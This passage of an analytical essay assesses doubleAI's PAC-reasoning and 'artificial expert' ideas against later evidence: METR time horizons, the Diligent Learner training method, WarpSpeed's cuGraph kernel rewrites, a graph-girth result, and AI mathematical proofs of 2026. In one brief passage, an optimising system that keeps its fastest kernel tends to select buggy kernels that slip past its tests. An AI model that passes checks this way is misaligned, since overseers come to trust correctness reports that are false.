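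The evidence on self-correction is mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a widely cited finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison it covers, GPT-3.5 was right 66 percent of the time and corrected 26.8 percent of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94 percent of the time and corrected only 16.7 percent. If a model corrects a sixth of its errors at every step, it can complete chains about 20 percent longer, but its success rate still falls exponentially as chains get longer. GPT-3.5 is now very old, though, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that revise their work at length.

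*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) challenges the 2024 proposal, which Noam Wies and Shashua also co-wrote. It analyses a model that attempts a solution, looks for its mistake after each failure, and becomes less likely to repeat the step it identified as the mistake. Wolf, Wies and Shashua prove that if the model finds its earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, even when its chance of succeeding at the first attempt shrinks exponentially.

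This result requires the model to detect errors early. If it notices mistakes only in the second half of a 40-step solution, it may be no more likely to get the first step right after about a million failed attempts. In a small experiment, Wolf and colleagues planted errors in arithmetic and algebra, and a small language model sometimes identified the exact step containing the error. They also found that reasoning models often failed because they kept returning to steps they had already rejected.

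So a model can in principle avoid exponential decay without testing its steps on samples, which the 2024 argument seemed to rule out. But the process in the theorem stops once the model reaches a correct solution, so something still has to recognize that the solution is correct.

Experience with long tasks also counts against the 2024 argument. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3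 either way, but would hardly change their rate of growth.

This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that such models can't go far beyond their training. But it doesn't refute the formula, because training can lower the error rate from one model to the next. If failures come at a constant rate, a horizon 27 times as long requires 1/27 the failure rate. METR's agents also have tools, and a typical long task involves debugging a system over many rounds, so the agents aren't purely intuitive reasoners. Some of their success may well come from the kind of checking that PAC-reasoning makes systematic.

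METR's data suggest that a single constant error rate is too simple. GPT-5 had a time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. The model presumably lacks some ability needed for the tasks it always fails. PAC-reasoning would not supply that ability, and the critic would keep rejecting the model's proposals.

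The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of how many risky steps it has. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

Results are weaker on everyday work inside AI companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally. Some of that difference may come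 from vague or impossible requests, and failures on those would be weak evidence about how errors accumulate.

A 50 percent success rate is also far from the precision of a top expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons at 80 percent reliability were about five times shorter than at 50 percent. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. METR does not report a horizon at 99 percent because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. At a constant failure rate, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The larger gap that Kwa and colleagues found suggests the true figure is lower.

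## What has been built on the idea, and how has it been received?

The 2024 theorems cover how to test proposals, but not how to generate good ones or how a search should recover from a wrong step. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua addressed these problems in July 2025 in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, which assumes a validator is available and introduces the Diligent Learner, a training method for language models.

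### The Diligent Learner

Their running example is a proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². One approach is to divide both sides by some number and compare the remainders. Dividing by 2 proves nothing, because the right side is even and the left side could be too. Dividing by 3 works. The right side leaves no remainder, while squares leave 0 or 1, and a and b can't both be multiples of 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2. A textbook would print only the attempt with 3, so a model trained on textbooks rarely sees what to do after an attempt fails.

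Every statement in the attempt with 2 is true, so a critic that checked each step for correctness would accept it. The Diligent Learner's validator therefore judges a finished chain of reasoning. The model extends one chain until it reaches an answer or a length limit. If the chain fails, the model returns to an earlier step and continues differently from there.

A partial chain counts as correct if some continuation within the length limit would satisfy the validator. The main theorem has two assumptions:

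- On nearly all problems, the model can learn to continue a correct chain with another correct step with at least some fixed probability, γ (gamma).
- Once a chain has gone wrong and run on long enough, the model can learn to identify the last point at which it was still correct.

Under these assumptions, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a model can learn efficiently from worked solutions that show only the successful path.

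Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the length limit is also 20, and γ is one half. A model that started over after each failure would need about a million attempts on average, or 21 million steps if it continued every attempt to the limit. The Diligent Learner makes one wrong turn at each position on average, follows it to the limit, and returns to where it went wrong. It needs about 230 steps in total.

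The saving depends on knowing how far to go back. Ordinary depth-first search goes back one step at a time. If the first step is wrong and every later step has two options, it could work through 524,288 dead ends before reconsidering the first step. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider it realistic to assume that the model can tell how far to go back, because mistakes are easier to see in hindsight. They add that the model may sometimes go back too little, as long as it seldom goes back too far.

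The assumption about γ is harder to accept for research problems. It implies that no step is extremely hard to think of, but a discovery often depends on one idea that nobody has had. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing that idea in one try, it will need about a million tries at that step, however well it backtracks.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also construct a problem on which plain imitation fails. The first step is to multiply a hidden half of a long list of +1s and −1s. Learning which half would take an exponentially long training run, so the model guesses the product and is right about half the time. Every later step is easy given the one before. During training, the model always sees the correct first result and learns the later steps almost perfectly, but when it is used, a wrong first guess carries through to the answer. The Diligent Learner can go back and change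 its guess.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), by other researchers, turns the method into a training framework called Pyligent. A validator labels the continuations that a model generates, and the framework makes training examples from both failed and successful branches. The first experiments test whether a model can learn recovery directly, and later ones use Sudoku and Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. The experiments also test the theorem's second assumption directly, by checking whether the model returns to a point from which a solution is still possible or only writes something in the form of a recovery.

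### FormulaOne and WarpSpeed

Also in July 2025, the company released FormulaOne, a benchmark of hard programming problems about graphs. Many require an efficient algorithm for adding up the weights of all sets of vertices with some property, on graphs that resemble trees. A general theorem in logic guarantees that such an algorithm exists, but finding it can take a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's o3, then among the strongest models, solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems with ten attempts at each. The company took this as a sign that models with broad knowledge can still lack expertise. Models have improved a great deal since then, so o3's score does not indicate what current ones can do.

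In March 2026, doubleAI announced WarpSpeed, the first system it presented as artificial expert intelligence. WarpSpeed had rewritten every kernel in cuGraph, NVIDIA's library for analysing graphs on graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. The company measured a mean speedup of 3.6 times, with every tested algorithm running faster and 55 percent running more than twice as fast. A minority of very large gains probably raised the mean. If the other 45 percent averaged a speedup of 1.5 times, the faster group averaged about 5.3 times.

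NVIDIA's engineers had tuned this code for a decade, but a general library has to work for many users and kinds of hardware. WarpSpeed tailors its kernels to a particular chip, which may account for some of the gain.

For the 2024 proposal, correctness matters more than speed. The two can also conflict, because a kernel that skips a rare case will often run faster. A system that keeps the fastest version it finds will therefore tend to select kernels with bugs that its tests miss.

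To prevent this, doubleAI uses what it calls PAC verification, which pairs an input generator with an algorithmic verifier. The generator supplies the random samples of the 2024 scheme, and the verifier serves as the example validator. For shortest paths, a verifier can confirm that no single link offers a shortcut and that each claimed distance matches a real route. Other tasks are harder to check. An algorithm that divides a network into communities may have many acceptable outputs, so its verifier needs a standard of quality.

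Under Lemma 1, the critic needs 9,904 samples to choose among 1,000 versions of a kernel with 95 percent confidence that the survivors err on at most one input in 1,000. Running that many tests often takes little computing time, which makes this a good field for the method. But a customer's graphs may look quite different from the generator's.

The company also gave the task to three general coding agents, which could check their work with cuGraph's own tests. According to doubleAI's verifiers, WarpSpeed was correct on all of the algorithms, Anthropic's Claude Code on 56 percent, OpenAI's Codex on 59 percent and Google's Gemini CLI on 22 percent. This comparison favours WarpSpeed, because it had the verifiers while it worked and the other agents did not. When the company gave them to Claude Code as well, it was correct on 75 percent. Access to the verifiers therefore accounts for 19 of the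 44 percentage points between Claude Code and WarpSpeed.

WarpSpeed, doubleAI's first artificial expert, relies on Claude Opus, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. The company's *WarpSpeed Approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reports that WarpSpeed adds its own verification framework, learning loop and reasoning techniques.

The same post reports results on a kernel benchmark that the makers of the coding tool Cursor had already used. WarpSpeed's kernels beat the benchmark's optimised kernels on 90 percent of the problems and ran 2.24 times as fast on average. A month earlier, Cursor's makers had reported figures of 63 percent and 1.38 times, after a team of agents had worked for three weeks.

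In October 2026, doubleAI launched its first commercial product, Maxwell. Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *doubleAI's Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs*. Speeding up existing software suits PAC-reasoning unusually well because the old program can serve as the reference implementation, which a system that writes new software does not have.

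### How the meaning of AEI changed

The 2024 paper used "artificial expert" to mean a system that could control its own error rate and report when it did not have an answer. By the time of the WarpSpeed release, doubleAI was using the term for systems that reliably surpass human experts. TechRadar's *AI can be relentless in a way that a human is not* likewise presents AEI as a way to move beyond merely competent AI in fields where experts are scarce. The article includes an interview with Gal Beniamini, one of the 2024 paper's nine authors.

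The newer meaning is easier to test, since anyone can time two versions of a library, but it covers different systems. A chess program would qualify under it, although the 2024 paper set out to go beyond narrow AI. A program that solved new problems slowly, with a known error rate, and output "I don't know" when it couldn't solve one would qualify only under the 2024 meaning. WarpSpeed's speedups are good evidence of superhuman performance at one kind of work, but much weaker evidence that it can handle unforeseen problems across a field or detect when it can't solve one.

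### A result in graph theory

Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* (2026) reported in October that doubleAI had solved the "longest path problem", open for 38 years, by raising a constant from 4/3 to 1.6. It described the problem as finding the longest path through a graph that never returns to the same point. The result seems to be about cycles instead, because the figures match a theorem that Kadria and Roditty's *A Tight Space Lower Bound for Pivot-Based Distance Oracles* (2026) credits to a doubleAI technical report.

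The theorem concerns a graph's girth, the length of its shortest cycle. If a graph has n vertices and each has d neighbours, the girth can be at most about 2 × log n, with the logarithm taken to base d − 1. In 1988, Alexander Lubotzky, Ralph Phillips and Peter Sarnak constructed graphs with a girth of about 4/3 × log n. The new construction raises the factor to 8/5 for arbitrarily large n, provided that d is one more than the cube of a prime power (d = 9, 28 or 65, for example). With nine neighbours per vertex and about a billion vertices, the girth is about 16, ignoring a constant. A factor of 4/3 would give about 13, and the upper limit is about 20.

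This closes 40 percent of the gap between the 1988 record and the ceiling, a substantial advance on an old problem. Whether any graphs come close to the ceiling is still unknown.

Kadria and Roditty of Bar-Ilan University call the new graph construction the best to date and use it to study data structures that store some of the distances in a network so that a program can quickly estimate the rest. For one common design, with estimates up to three times the true distance, they prove that some networks with m links need storage of roughly m^1.5 if a conjecture about girth is true. With the new graphs, they can prove a lower bound of about m^1.4 without the conjecture. The same argument with the 1988 graphs would give a bound of about m^1.33.

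A theorem about arbitrarily large graphs needs a proof, so testing on samples can at most have helped the system find the construction.

Globes reported that doubleAI's result cost less than $2,000, several thousand times less than OpenAI had spent on comparable problems. That ratio fits OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. But doubleAI's price isn't remarkable compared with that of the 722 OpenAI studies described in the same article. These contain proofs of open problems, most of them produced by a single agent, at an average cost equivalent to three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro.

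### Investors, press and academics

The startup doubleAI has raised more than $220 million, most recently at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026). Nvidia, which owns the library that WarpSpeed rewrote, invested in the latest round. In August 2026, Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026) reported that Shashua had stepped down as Mobileye's chief executive to concentrate on the startup.

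Press coverage has mostly repeated the company's own account. Globes quoted the paper's abstract when it came out, and CTech reported the founders' belief that AEI could outperform current AI platforms. Trade press coverage of WarpSpeed was similar. *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA's GPU Code* (Schweiger, 2026) attributed the speedup claims to the company and reported Shashua's view that language models collapse when data is scarce and validation is complex. Globes later contrasted doubleAI's conservative testing with the AI giants' reliance on language models of "dubious reliability", but the contrast is less clear than that because WarpSpeed itself uses a language model, Claude Opus.

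*Search, Fail, Recover* builds on the Diligent Learner, and Kadria and Roditty use the graph construction, but neither work tests the 2024 theory's sample bounds or decomposition oracle. This academic interest in the company's later work does not show that the 2024 theory has been accepted. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rely on the 2024 paper for validation, but they are citing their own work, so this is not independent support.

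### Generality and the proofs of 2026

The best new evidence on the case against generality comes from mathematics, mostly from other companies. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about graphs. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon told Scientific American that the proof was surprisingly short. By the end of November, AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Anthropic's Claude had produced a 70-page proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Leslie Valiant, the founder of PAC learning, made that conjecture in 1979.

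Shashua told Globes that mathematics had reached an "AlphaGo Zero moment", a reference to DeepMind's 2017 program, whose moves in the board game Go looked alien to experts. Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture impressed him most, and he said no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools it did.

This looks like a success for generality. Language models from companies that pursue general AI went well beyond anything in their training, although the 2024 paper held that great achievements come from specialists and that a reasoner with a fixed error rate can't go far beyond its training. Shashua's praise suggests how breadth may have helped, since a system with knowledge of many fields can bring in a tool that specialists would overlook.

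The proofs also fit the paper's emphasis on checking. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so a model can make many bad guesses as long as the checker rejects them. Shashua seems to agree. According to the Hebrew original of Gilead's interview (2026), he said that the lack of absolute verification keeps the revolution from spreading to software, physics and chemistry for now.

But a reliable checker isn't enough. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Every solution had to pass the proof checker Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none. All five had the same perfect checker, so the difference must lie in how well they searched. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that companies announce successes and not failures.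 The same caution applies to doubleAI's graph result, since its significance depends partly on how many other problems the system tried.

The evidence therefore supports the paper's case for validators much better than its case against generality. The mathematics work and WarpSpeed both combined a broadly capable model with a strict check suited to the field. Formal proof does not support PAC-reasoning in particular, because a proof checker gives certainty about one argument rather than estimating an error rate from samples.

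The sampling method would matter most in the fields Shashua named, which lack absolute verification. Software is the easiest of these fields, and WarpSpeed is a promising result there. The announced results do not yet include a comparable success in physics or chemistry.
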